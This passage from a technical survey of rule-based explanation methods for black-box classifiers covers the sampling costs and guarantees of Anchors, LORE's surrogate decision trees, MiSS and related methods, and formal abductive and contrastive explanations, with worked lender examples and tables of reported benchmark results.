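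| 1 | no guarantor | 1/4 | 1/2 | reject, extend |
| 2 | high income, no past default | 1 | 1/4 | accept |
| 2 | high income, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 | reject |
| 2 | no past default, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 | reject |
| 3 | all three | 1 | 1/8 | discard without testing |

The beam has room for ten rules and there are never more than three candidates, so the algorithm keeps them all, even "no guarantor", and doesn't need KL-LUCB to choose among them. The full description of the applicant has lower coverage than the anchor already found, so the algorithm doesn't use any queries on it.

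With a beam width of 1, KL-LUCB would first have to select either "high income" or "no past default". Both lead to the same two-condition anchor in the next round, so greedy search also finds the right anchor here.

### What certainty costs

Accepting "high income, no past default" takes many copies, even though none of them will ever disagree. Suppose that $n$ copies have all received the original output. If the rule's true precision were below $\tau$, the probability of such a record would be less than $\tau^n$. To bring this down to $\delta$, the algorithm needs

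$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\tau}$$

copies. For $\tau=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 copies are enough. The same formula gives the following minimums for other settings:

| Threshold $\tau$ | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |

Making the risk five times smaller increases the number of copies by about half. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increases it fivefold.

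KL-LUCB's bounds need more copies than this. When every copy agrees, $\hat p$ is 1 and $d(1,q)$ is $-\ln q$, so the lower bound is $e^{-\beta/n}$. It reaches $\tau$ when $n=\beta/(-\ln\tau)$. If $\beta$ were $\ln(1/\delta)$, this would again give 59 copies, but that figure is for a single rule tested once on a number of copies fixed in advance. KL-LUCB needs a larger $\beta$ because it compares $K$ rules and checks their bounds after every round, which creates many more chances for a misleading result.

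The extra terms in $\beta$ limit the risk of error for one rule in round $t$ to $\delta/(k_1Kt^\alpha)$. Adding up this limit over the $K$ rules cancels the $K$, and the sum of $1/t^\alpha$ over all rounds is at most $1+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}$, which is less than $k_1$. The total risk therefore stays below $\delta$ however long the sampling continues.

For the lender's three single-condition rules and Seldon's constants, $\beta$ is 10.1 in the first round, so a rule would need 197 copies without a disagreement to reach a lower bound of 0.95. By round 100 it would need 296. Seldon's code also adds $\ln\beta$ to $\beta$, which raises these numbers. Its value of 405.5 for $k_1$ is very cautious, because with $\alpha=1.1$ any value above 11 would satisfy the condition.

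Confirming a rule that barely passes takes many more copies than confirming a perfect one. With the lender's second group of applicants, "high income" only just passes. If its observed precision is exactly 0.96, raising the lower bound above 0.95 takes about 2,700 copies, even with the smaller $\beta$ of $\ln(1/\delta)$. Seldon's looser test needs about 120. This saving probably explains why Seldon uses the looser test, but a threshold of 0.95 is then a weaker guarantee.

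### What δ covers

The published guarantee for KL-LUCB covers one choice from one set of candidates. Each time the rule grows, the algorithm makes another choice, with its own risk $\delta$ of not being near-optimal. The probability that at least one choice fails is at most the sum of these risks. For a search that makes nine choices with $\delta=0.05$, the probability that all nine are near-optimal is therefore only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.55. The true probability may be much higher, since the bounds are cautious.

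Choosing near-optimal candidates at each step doesn't guarantee a near-optimal rule either. The most precise one-condition candidate may not be part of the anchor with the largest coverage, and even a beam of ten candidates can drop one of that anchor's conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that beam search is more likely than greedy search to find an anchor with higher coverage. Other algorithms offer guarantees on the rule's length.

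Repeated acceptance tests also raise the risk of accepting a rule whose precision is below $\tau$. The objective requires each accepted rule to reach $\tau$ with probability $1-\delta$, but the algorithm may test many rules before it accepts one. If it tests ten rules whose precision is just below the threshold, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

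Seldon's code partly corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by $1+(B-1)m$, where $m$ is the number of predicates available. For $B=10$ and the lender's three predicates, it divides by 28, and a rule with a perfect record then needs 124 copies instead of 59 to bring its lower bound to 0.95. With a beam width of 1, the code makes no correction. It never allows for the number of rule lengths tested or for rechecking the bounds after each new batch of copies.

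The code also reuses earlier copies. If a copy drawn to test "high income" happens to have no past default, the code counts it towards "high income, no past default" too. This saves queries, but the algorithm extended "high income" partly because the model's predictions for its copies matched the original prediction, so reusing them may make the longer rule look slightly too precise.

Coverage is also an estimate, and $\delta$ doesn't apply to it. Seldon's code uses 10,000 samples by default. For a rule that covers a tenth of inputs, the standard error is then 0.003, which rarely matters unless two anchors have almost the same coverage.

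$\delta=0.05$ does not mean that 95% of the anchors a user receives have a precision of at least 0.95. To get that assurance for a particular rule, a user can draw fresh copies after the search and test only that rule on them. If there are no disagreements, 59 copies are enough.

### The 2016 forerunner

In the workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues instead looked for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95, using length to represent the effort of reading it. The shortest rule doesn't always have the largest coverage. A rule with two conditions that each hold for 90% of inputs can cover 81% of inputs, while a rule with a single rare condition might cover 10%.

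The 2016 algorithm, called aLIME, was also greedy. At each step it sampled until Hoeffding bounds on the differences in precision showed that one condition was clearly better than all the others. A Hoeffding bound's margin of error does not depend on the observed precision. For one rule tested on $n$ copies, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. The idea came from Hoeffding trees, decision trees that learn from a stream of data. aLIME had the advantage over them that it could choose where to sample, so it could draw more copies where the comparison was still close. The paper omitted the algorithm's details for lack of space.

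Switching to Kullback–Leibler bounds matters most for anchors, because their precision is close to 1. With a Hoeffding bound, a rule with no disagreements would need 600 copies before its lower bound reached 0.95, about ten times the 59 copies calculated above. The Hoeffding margin is wide because it has to hold even for a rule that is right half the time, whose results vary far more than those of a rule that is nearly always right. In Kaufmann's simulations, the algorithms with Kullback–Leibler bounds consistently needed fewer samples than the versions with Hoeffding bounds.

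### Long rules and conflicting rules

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an anchor may be very long when the input lies near the model's decision boundary, as in the income example with nine conditions. A simple points system shows how. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least four points. A guarantor is worth four points, and four other yes-or-no features are worth one point each. All five features are independent, and each is true half the time.

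An applicant with all five features has eight points, well above the cutoff. For this applicant, the condition "has a guarantor" is an anchor with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. An applicant with the four minor features and no guarantor has exactly four points. Fixing three of those features gives a precision of only 3/4, so the anchor has to include all four, and its coverage is 1/16. The second applicant's rule is longer because the approval depended on all four features.

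Rare outputs can also require long rules. If a lender approves only people who answer yes to at least eight of nine independent questions, it refuses 98% of applicants. The empty rule explains every refusal, while a rule for an approval needs eight conditions and has a coverage of 1/256. A better search algorithm wouldn't help in either example, because no shorter rule reaches the threshold.

The second problem is that two anchors with different outputs can apply to the same input. In the lender's second group of applicants, "high income, therefore approve" is an anchor with a precision of 0.96, and "past default and no guarantor, therefore refuse" is an anchor with a precision of 1. An applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor meets the conditions of both, and the lender refuses them.

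Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare because anchors are so precise. Every input in the overlap must be an exception to at least one of the two rules, so if both rules are tested under the same $D$, the probability of the overlap is at most

$$(1-\tau)\left(\text{cov}(A_1)+\text{cov}(A_2)\right).$$

For the lender this limit is 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.04) = 0.027, and the actual overlap is 0.02. However, every high earner the lender refuses falls within the overlap, and these may be the people most likely to ask for an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user to any conflict, investigating further and perhaps raising the threshold. A threshold of 0.97 would remove this conflict, since "high income" would no longer qualify.

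### Faster searches and stable results

The algorithm spends most of its running time drawing copies and querying the model. With a large language model, each explanation can take several minutes and incur a charge for every query. *MAnchors* reduces this time and expense by reusing work from earlier explanations. While explaining an input, the algorithm stores an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of about 0.8. Such rules are short and general, so they are more likely than finished anchors to suit other inputs.

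When a new input arrives, the algorithm looks for the most similar input in its memory. If none is similar enough, it runs Anchors from the beginning. Otherwise it adapts the stored rule, first replacing each condition with the closest equivalent in the new input. For example, the rule "best" for a film review might become "nice" for a review of a helpful person. The algorithm then adds conditions with the usual search until the rule reaches the threshold.

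The researchers compared the two methods on 1,600 people from the income dataset, 2,100 film comments and 2,000 images.

| Task | Model | Anchors, seconds per input | MAnchors, seconds per input | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
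| Sentiment | random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Sentiment | Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images | YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

The speed-up was largest for the language model Llama, where each query is slow and sampling takes most of the time. Speed-ups were smaller for Gemma-2-2B, another language model, at 4.56 and 2.91 times on two other text datasets.

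The faster explanations were slightly worse. For Llama, the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, while precision was nearly identical. If the stored input isn't similar enough, the adapted rule starts with unhelpful conditions and the search has to add others to compensate. The researchers had tuned the method for speed while allowing average changes of up to 10% in coverage and 25% in length, so these losses were within the limits they had set. On one of the Gemma datasets, coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13.

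The experiments also used $\delta=0.6$, which the paper calls the default for Anchors, although Ribeiro and colleagues published 0.05. By the paper's definition, a $\delta$ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold, so a single rule with no disagreements would need 10 copies instead of 59. The measured speed-ups therefore don't show how much time the method would save under the stricter published setting.

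*MAnchors* also describes a different approach by Mor and colleagues, who speed up combining many local anchors into a global explanation. They tune the algorithm's settings and skip some inputs, which doesn't help a user who wants one particular output explained.

Speeding up Anchors can also affect its stability, meaning whether it gives the same explanation each time for the same input. Anchors is already somewhat unstable because it relies on random copies and treats candidates within $\varepsilon$ of each other as equally good. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, chance decides which of the original lender's two one-condition anchors the applicant sees. Lopardo and colleagues' results for very confident predictions fit this pattern. Reusing stored rules can add more variation by making an explanation depend on which inputs the system explained earlier, so two applicants with identical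 files could get different rules if they applied at different times.

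## Rules taken from a local surrogate model

Anchors tests candidate conditions directly on the black-box model. Another approach trains a simple model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the black-box model near the input, and then extracts a rule from the surrogate. The surrogate is usually a small decision tree, in which each answer to a question leads to another question or to a leaf that gives an output. The conditions on an input's path to its leaf form a rule.

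The main example is LORE (local rule-based explanations), which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. It works on tabular data and on models with two possible outputs.

### Generating the neighbours

LORE first creates about 1,000 altered copies of the input $x$. The model gives half of them the same output as $x$ and the rest the other output. LORE finds each half with a separate run of a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population and keeps its fittest members.

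Each run starts with 500 identical copies of $x$ and lasts ten generations. In each generation, the algorithm selects the fittest copies, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces other values with random ones drawn from the data. For the half that should keep the original output, the fitness of a copy $z$ is

$$\text{fitness}(z)=\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}+(1-d(x,z))-\mathbf{1}_{z=x},$$

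where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. For the other half, the first term is 1 if the outputs differ. The last term discourages exact copies of $x$.

In the original lender example, $d$ could be the share of the three answers that differ. The applicant has a high income, no past default and no guarantor. The lender still approves a copy with a guarantor, so that copy's fitness in the first run is 1 + 2/3 = 1.67, while an exact copy scores 1. In the second run, a copy with a past default scores 1.67, because the lender refuses it and only one answer has changed.

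The second run favours the nearest inputs with the other output, so many neighbours lie close to the model's decision boundary, which helps the tree locate it. Guidotti and colleagues criticise LIME for generating random copies without considering how the two outputs are distributed around $x$.

An equal split between outputs also prevents the empty rules that Anchors can return when one output is very common. However, it makes a rule's precision in the neighbourhood a poor guide to its precision on real inputs. Suppose a rule covers all 500 neighbours with the original output and 25 of the other 500. Its precision in the neighbourhood is 500/525, or about 0.95. If only a tenth of real inputs get the original output, and the rule covers all of those and 5% of the rest, its precision on real inputs is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69.

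### Reading rules off the tree

LORE labels the neighbours with the model's outputs and fits a decision tree to them. Fitting the tree also sets the cuts for numerical features, which avoids the problem with percentiles described earlier. If a model approves incomes above 30,000, and the neighbourhood includes a refusal at 29,800 and an approval at 30,100, the cut can fall between them.

The path that $x$ takes gives the factual rule, which explains the output for $x$. The other paths give counterfactual rules, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes as having the same structure as factual rules but leading to a different output.

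Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant who is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The factual rule is "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or lower, therefore deny". Four paths in the tree lead to a loan:

| Path to a loan | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| age 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| age above 17 and up to 25, other job | 1 |
| age above 25, other job, income 1,500 or lower | 2 |
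| age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions, here the first two. It then makes the smallest change to the applicant that satisfies each path, such as raising the income to just over 900. Counting conditions doesn't measure how hard a change would be or whether it is possible. One counterfactual in the paper includes a change of race.

A factual rule can also contain conditions it doesn't need, because the path includes every test on the way to the leaf. Suppose a tree fits all eight cases of the lender example perfectly. A standard learning algorithm would split on the guarantor first, because that split best separates approvals from refusals. The applicant's path is then "no guarantor, high income, no past default", whereas the anchor leaves out the guarantor and covers twice as many cases.

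### Fidelity to the model

LORE's rules always hold for the tree, but they hold for the model only where the two agree. Guidotti and colleagues measured agreement in several places, using three datasets about people (incomes, rearrest risk and credit) and three types of model. The average results were:

| Where the tree and the model are compared | Score |
|---|---|
| all neighbours used to train the tree | 0.993 |
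| neighbours covered by the factual rule | 0.959 |
| the explained input itself | 0.962 |
| neighbours covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| inputs changed to satisfy a counterfactual rule | 0.588 |

The scores for groups of neighbours are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of relevant cases found, so they aren't exactly the fidelity defined earlier. The other two scores are simple rates of agreement.

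The first score is the least informative, because it tests the tree on its own training data. The third means that the tree and the model gave different outputs for about 4% of inputs, so for those inputs LORE explained an output the model had not produced. The last score matters most to someone who wants a different decision, because it means that about 41% of the suggested changes would not have altered the model's output. One likely reason is that LORE suggests the smallest change that would alter the tree's output. If the tree's income threshold is 900 and the model's is 950, an applicant who raises their income to 901 will still be refused.

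Four simpler ways of generating neighbours did no better on the same measure, scoring between 0.349 and 0.501. A single tree for the whole test set agreed with the model on the explained input less often than LORE did (0.902 compared with 0.942 for rearrest risk), even though it was twelve levels deep and LORE's trees averaged fewer than five.

### When the rule fits the tree but not the model

The lender example shows why a rule taken from a high-fidelity surrogate can still be imprecise. Suppose the neighbourhood contains only five of the eight kinds of applicant, including the kind whose approval we want to explain.

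| High income | No past default | Guarantor | In neighbourhood | Lender | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | no | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | yes | no | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | no | approve | refuse |
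| no | no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |

The single question "Is income high?" separates the five kinds perfectly, so the tree stops there. Its fidelity in the neighbourhood is 1, and the rule "high income, therefore approve" has no exceptions in the tree. But over all eight cases, the rule has a precision of 3/4 and the tree has a fidelity of 5/8.

High fidelity over a wider region doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. If the neighbourhood contained every kind of applicant except the one being explained, a tree that tests only for a guarantor would separate approvals from refusals. It would match the lender in seven of the eight cases and be wrong only for the applicant being explained, for whom it would give the rule "no guarantor, therefore refuse". The fitness function makes this more likely by discouraging exact copies of $x$. The example exaggerates the danger, since inputs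 with numerical features usually have nearly identical neighbours that can stand in for $x$.

A LORE explanation should therefore come with the tree's output for $x$, the tree's fidelity on fresh inputs from a stated region, and the rule's precision under a stated distribution. The test on fresh copies described for anchors can be used to check the rule's precision. LORE doesn't include such a test, although it would add only 59 queries to the roughly 10,000 that ten generations of 1,000 neighbours require.

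A later version of LORE addresses some of these problems. It generates several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one, so that a single unusual neighbourhood has less influence on the rule. If the merged tree and the model give different outputs for $x$, the algorithm starts again. Users can also specify features that must not change, such as age. The method discards a changed input if the model doesn't give it the new output. Each explanation takes longer because the algorithm runs several genetic searches.

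### Adding constraints with ReasonX

LORE returns a fixed set of rules, whereas *ReasonX* lets users ask their own questions about a decision tree. The tree can be the model itself or a surrogate that approximates it, either everywhere or in one neighbourhood. ReasonX turns each path into a set of linear inequalities, adds the input's values and any conditions from the user, and discards combinations that have no solution.

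In the paper's introductory example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if $0<T_1+T_2<100$, where $T_1$ is the room temperature in degrees Celsius and $T_2$ is the warming from a heater. With $T_1=-10$ and $T_2=20$, the sum is 10, so the water is liquid. The inequality is the factual rule, and it describes the boundary more simply than separate conditions on $T_1$ and $T_2$ could.

If a user asks what would change the output while the room stays at −10, the inequalities give $T_2\le 10$ or $T_2\ge 110$. ReasonX can also minimise the distance from the original input, which here means lowering $T_2$ from 20 to 10. If the user leaves $T_2$ unspecified and asks which values keep the water liquid, the answer is any value between 10 and 110, and this one explanation covers a whole group of inputs. Users can also look for one change that works for two people, or compare the explanations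 of two models.

These answers are exact for the tree, but *ReasonX* states that they apply to a black-box model only if the tree has sufficiently high fidelity. It therefore attaches a confidence value to each leaf. For a surrogate tree, this value estimates the probability that the black-box model gives the leaf's output. It is closer to a rule's precision than the average fidelity of the whole tree is.

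However, adding a constraint can make that estimate misleading. A leaf might match the model for 95% of its inputs but have all its errors in one small region. A user's constraints might select that region, so a constrained rule needs its own estimate.

### From attributions to rules for time series

A time series, such as a heart recording, often has several channels, each with a value at every time step. A series with 500 steps and three channels has 1,500 values, so Anchors would have to compare about 1,500 candidate conditions each time it added one to the rule.

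Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, reduce the search by starting from feature attributions. These come from LIME, whose linear model is a local surrogate, or from SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the output using a method from game theory. PHAR selects the time steps and channels with the largest attributions. It then looks for ranges within which these values can vary without changing the model's output. A rule might include the condition "channel 2 at step 40 is between 0.3 and 0.7".

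PHAR uses attributions to choose the features for its rules, so attribution methods that highlight different features can lead to different rules for the same output. PHAR can combine rules from LIME, SHAP and Anchors into one, taking account of their coverage, confidence and length. The combined rule needs testing again because its precision can be lower than that of the original rules.

Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on a public archive of time series datasets. They report that it performed about as well as Anchors, handled long series more efficiently and explained more of the inputs. PHAR also marks the ranges on a plot of the original series, so a specialist can check whether they coincide with a meaningful event.

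### Anchors and surrogates compared

Guidotti and colleagues, who developed LORE, found that its rules had similar precision to those from Anchors and consistently higher coverage. LORE was also more stable. When they explained the same input ten times, the average overlap between the features in LORE's rules ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 for neural networks and support vector machines (another type of classifier), compared with 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors. This measure ignores changes in a rule's cut points.

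Xing and Lagniez (2026) report a more recent comparison in *MiSS*, and they too were testing their own method. MiSS looks for the smallest set of features that preserves an output with at least a chosen probability. A logic solver proposes sets, and MiSS tests each one on altered copies of the input using Kullback–Leibler bounds, much as Anchors does. Besides Anchors and LORE, the comparison includes SkopeRules, which extracts rules from a collection of trees, and CORELS, which searches for a provably optimal list of rules.

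MiSS was designed for point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in three dimensions. Xing and Lagniez divide each object into regions and treat each region as a feature. To test a set of regions, they keep those regions and replace the others with patches from other objects. They also ran the methods on ten tabular datasets with a logistic regression model. The table gives results for one neural network, PointMLP, on two collections of objects. It also gives results for Optdigits, a tabular dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features. "MiSS, first" stops at the first set that passes the test.

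| Method | ModelNet40 precision / coverage | Seconds | ShapeNet precision / coverage | Seconds | Optdigits precision / coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 58.6% / 35.2% | 52.9 | 93.8% / 50.1% | 20.2 | 74.6% / 46.5% | 2.23 |
| LORE | 62.4% / 19.0% | 26.3 | 94.8% / 43.4% | 38.1 | 71.1% / 46.5% | 0.08 |
| SkopeRules | 65.8% / 14.8% | 30.4 | 93.5% / 42.4% | 39.8 | 73.2% / 44.5% | 0.09 |
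| CORELS | 64.0% / 15.0% | 10.3 | 94.2% / 38.2% | 11.8 | 79.3% / 27.6% | 0.03 |
| MiSS | 87.0% / 14.9% | 39.0 | 95.0% / 45.2% | 36.1 | 81.5% / 31.0% | 34.92 |
| MiSS, first | 86.9% / 14.6% | 22.7 | 95.3% / 45.1% | 4.1 | 81.9% / 30.6% | 11.99 |

MiSS had much higher precision than the other methods on ModelNet40 with this network. With another network, PointNet, the full version of MiSS reached 90.2%, compared with 83.3% for Anchors and 83.1% for LORE. On ShapeNet, the methods were within two percentage points of each other. CORELS had the highest precision on seven of the ten tabular datasets, and a version of MiSS had the highest on the other three.

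Neither Anchors nor LORE was clearly better overall. Each had higher precision than the other on five tabular datasets and in two of the four point-cloud tests. Anchors had higher coverage in all four point-cloud tests. LORE was much faster on Optdigits, but on most of the other tabular datasets both took less than a tenth of a second.

Xing and Lagniez measure coverage by drawing random sets of features and finding the share that contain all the features in the explanation. In the point-cloud tests, each region has a one-half chance of being in a random set, so an explanation with $k$ regions has an expected coverage of $2^{-k}$. Coverage near 50% therefore suggests that most explanations contain a single region. It doesn't measure how many other objects the explanation applies to, and it can't be compared with LORE's coverage of people in a test set.

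The precision measure also favours MiSS, because MiSS searches directly for feature sets that preserve the output under replacement, whereas LORE fits a tree to its own neighbourhood. The other methods had to be adapted to point clouds. On eight of the ten tabular datasets, LORE and SkopeRules have the same precision and coverage to two decimal places. Such different algorithms would rarely match so closely, so the adapted versions may have chosen the same features, and the results may not reflect how the original LORE performs.

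MiSS is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set only if it completes its search and adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The lender example breaks the second condition, since at a threshold of 0.7 "high income" is sufficient but "high income, no guarantor" isn't. MiSS rules out every subset of a set it rejects. It would still find "high income" because it tests single features first, but it could miss a shorter explanation with several features if it had already rejected a larger set containing them.

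## Rules proved to hold for every input

Anchors and LORE can both return rules that have exceptions. The lender's rule "high income, no past default" has none, which makes it an abductive explanation, also known as a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation. Formally, a set of features $S$ qualifies for an input $x$ if

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S,$$

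where $z_S=x_S$ means that $z$ and $x$ have the same values for the features in $S$.

This definition doesn't use a perturbation distribution, so an abductive explanation remains valid when the mix of applicants changes. But a single exception disqualifies a rule. "High income" fails because the lender refuses an applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor. It would fail even if only one applicant in a million fitted that description.

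The full description of an input always guarantees the prediction, so researchers look for minimal explanations, which contain no unnecessary condition. A minimum explanation has the fewest conditions possible. Suppose an applicant has a high income, no past default and a guarantor. Having a guarantor is enough to ensure approval, and so is having a high income and no past default. Both explanations are minimal, but only the first is a minimum explanation, because it has one condition instead of two.

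### Deleting conditions one at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, find minimal explanations by greedy deletion. The algorithm starts with the full description of the input and deletes conditions one at a time. After each deletion, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints has a solution) searches for an input that meets the remaining conditions but gets a different output. The algorithm restores the condition if the solver finds such an input, and leaves it out if the solver proves that none exists.

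For the original applicant, who has no guarantor, the algorithm works as follows:

| Condition to delete | Conditions left | Exception found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income | no past default, no guarantor | low income, no past default, no guarantor: refused | restore |
| no past default | high income, no guarantor | high income, past default, no guarantor: refused | restore |
| no guarantor | high income, no past default | none | delete |

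The algorithm needs only one pass, with one solver call per feature, because adding conditions to an abductive explanation never introduces an exception. If deleting "high income" allows an exception while the other two conditions are in place, the same exception remains possible after one or both of those are deleted.

The order of deletion can change the result. For the applicant who also has a guarantor, an algorithm that deletes the guarantor first ends with "high income, no past default", while one that deletes income first ends with the guarantor alone. Greedy deletion therefore guarantees a minimal explanation, from which no condition can be removed, but not a minimum one, which has the fewest conditions possible. Finding a minimum explanation can take an exponential number of solver calls.

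A solver needs a logical description of the model, so these methods can't treat the model as a black box. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva wrote such a description for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint that links the test results along the path to the score at its end. Numerical features affect the output only through the thresholds in the trees, so one yes-or-no variable per threshold is enough.

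The paper's smallest example uses seven decision trees to classify animals. Each tree tests one condition and gives a score to one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
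| invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| mammal | milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

A bear gives milk, and 0.3615 is higher than any score another class can reach, so "gives milk" is a complete explanation of why the model calls a bear a mammal.

The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with four conditions (no hair, no milk, no fins and a condition about teeth), though the model doesn't use hair or teeth. A toad from the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because having no tail gives that class 0.0079 and the toad isn't venomous.

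Greedy deletion gave six conditions instead: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. When these hold, "reptile" scores at least −0.0445 and no other class can score above −0.0537. Replacing the tail condition with "venomous" gives another minimal explanation.

### Contrastive examples

A contrastive example is a set of features that can be changed to alter the output while all other features stay the same. Here too, researchers usually want minimal sets. The original applicant has two, income alone and default record alone, because changing either one leads to a refusal.

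In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The minimal abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

If an explanation shares no features with some contrastive example, altering the features in that example could change the output while the explanation's features stay the same, so the explanation would have an exception. If it shares at least one feature with every contrastive example, the features outside it contain no complete contrastive example, so altering them cannot change the output.

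| Applicant | Minimal abductive explanations | Minimal contrastive examples |
|---|---|---|
| high income, no past default, no guarantor | {income, default record} | {income}, {default record} |
| high income, no past default, guarantor | {guarantor}, {income, default record} | {guarantor, income}, {guarantor, default record} |

This duality can reveal mistakes that people make when they inspect a model by eye. The 2020 paper uses a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skip" for long items, and "read" for short items if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the paper names "short, new thread" as the only abductive explanation. But "short, known author" also guarantees the output. The contrastive examples are {length} and {thread, author}, and their minimal hitting sets include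 both explanations.

The duality also helps find minimum explanations. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), which mainly concerns proofs over several time steps, computing the contrastive examples and then finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly. The hitting-set problem is hard in theory, but modern optimisation programs can solve it in practice.

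*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that, for a decision tree with yes-or-no features, an algorithm can list all contrastive examples in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For each path to a different output, the algorithm notes the set of conditions that the input fails. It then keeps only the sets that contain no smaller set of failed conditions from another path. No algorithm can list all abductive explanations in polynomial time.

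### Testing anchors against every possible input

One solver call can check whether an anchor is also an abductive explanation by searching for an input that meets the anchor's conditions but gets a different output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva ran this check on boosted trees for five datasets about people, with 50 trees per class and at most three questions on each path. They called an anchor optimistic ("incorrect" in the table) if it had an exception, pessimistic ("redundant") if it had none but contained an unnecessary condition, and realistic ("correct") if it was a minimal abductive explanation.

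| Dataset | Inputs | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct | Conditions per anchor | Conditions per minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrests (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Rearrests (COMPAS) | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

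Anchors is designed only to achieve a high average precision over $D$, and these results don't show that it fails to do so. Ribeiro and colleagues said in their 2016 workshop paper that $D$ may even depend on the input being explained. A rule with a precision of 0.95 can have many exceptions, but it is incorrect by the solver's test if it has even one. The 99.4% is the share of anchors with at least one exception anywhere, not the share of inputs for which they fail.

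*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defends the stricter test by citing Ribeiro and colleagues' verbal description of an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". If that were literally true, every anchor would pass the solver's test. This is a fair objection to the wording, which a user may well remember better than the formula, but not to the algorithm, which was never designed to eliminate all exceptions.

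The results for loans show that the two standards can agree when the model is simple. Minimal explanations for loans needed only 1.4 conditions on average, so a short anchor usually held without exceptions. For German credit, a rule without exceptions needed nine conditions on average, so an anchor with two was very unlikely to hold for every input.

The researchers tested LIME in the same way and found exceptions to between 24.0% and 94.1% of its explanations, depending on the dataset. LIME did better than Anchors on four of the five datasets. However, LIME needs the user to specify how many features to return, and the researchers set this number to the length of a minimal explanation they had already computed. Anchors was not given this information, and its rules were shorter.

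When an anchor has exceptions, the solver can also repair it. The algorithm runs greedy deletion on the full description of the input but tries to delete the conditions outside the anchor first, so that the anchor's conditions are more likely to remain. For the lender's rule "high income", this adds "no past default". Repairs took on average 0.12 to 0.41 seconds for four of the datasets and 8.26 seconds for German credit.

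### How often the rules fail

Counting a rule's exceptions is more informative than finding one. Narodytska and colleagues counted them in the study of binarised networks (those with weights and activations of −1 or 1) described earlier. The precision calculated from these counts was lower than the reported precision, by between 0.13 (for loans) and 0.34 (for incomes).

These counts were guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.8 in either direction, but Narodytska and colleagues relied on earlier tests in which the actual error was about 4%. If these counts were as accurate, counting error can't explain the gap for incomes. The counts also included impossible combinations of features, which is a more important source of uncertainty.

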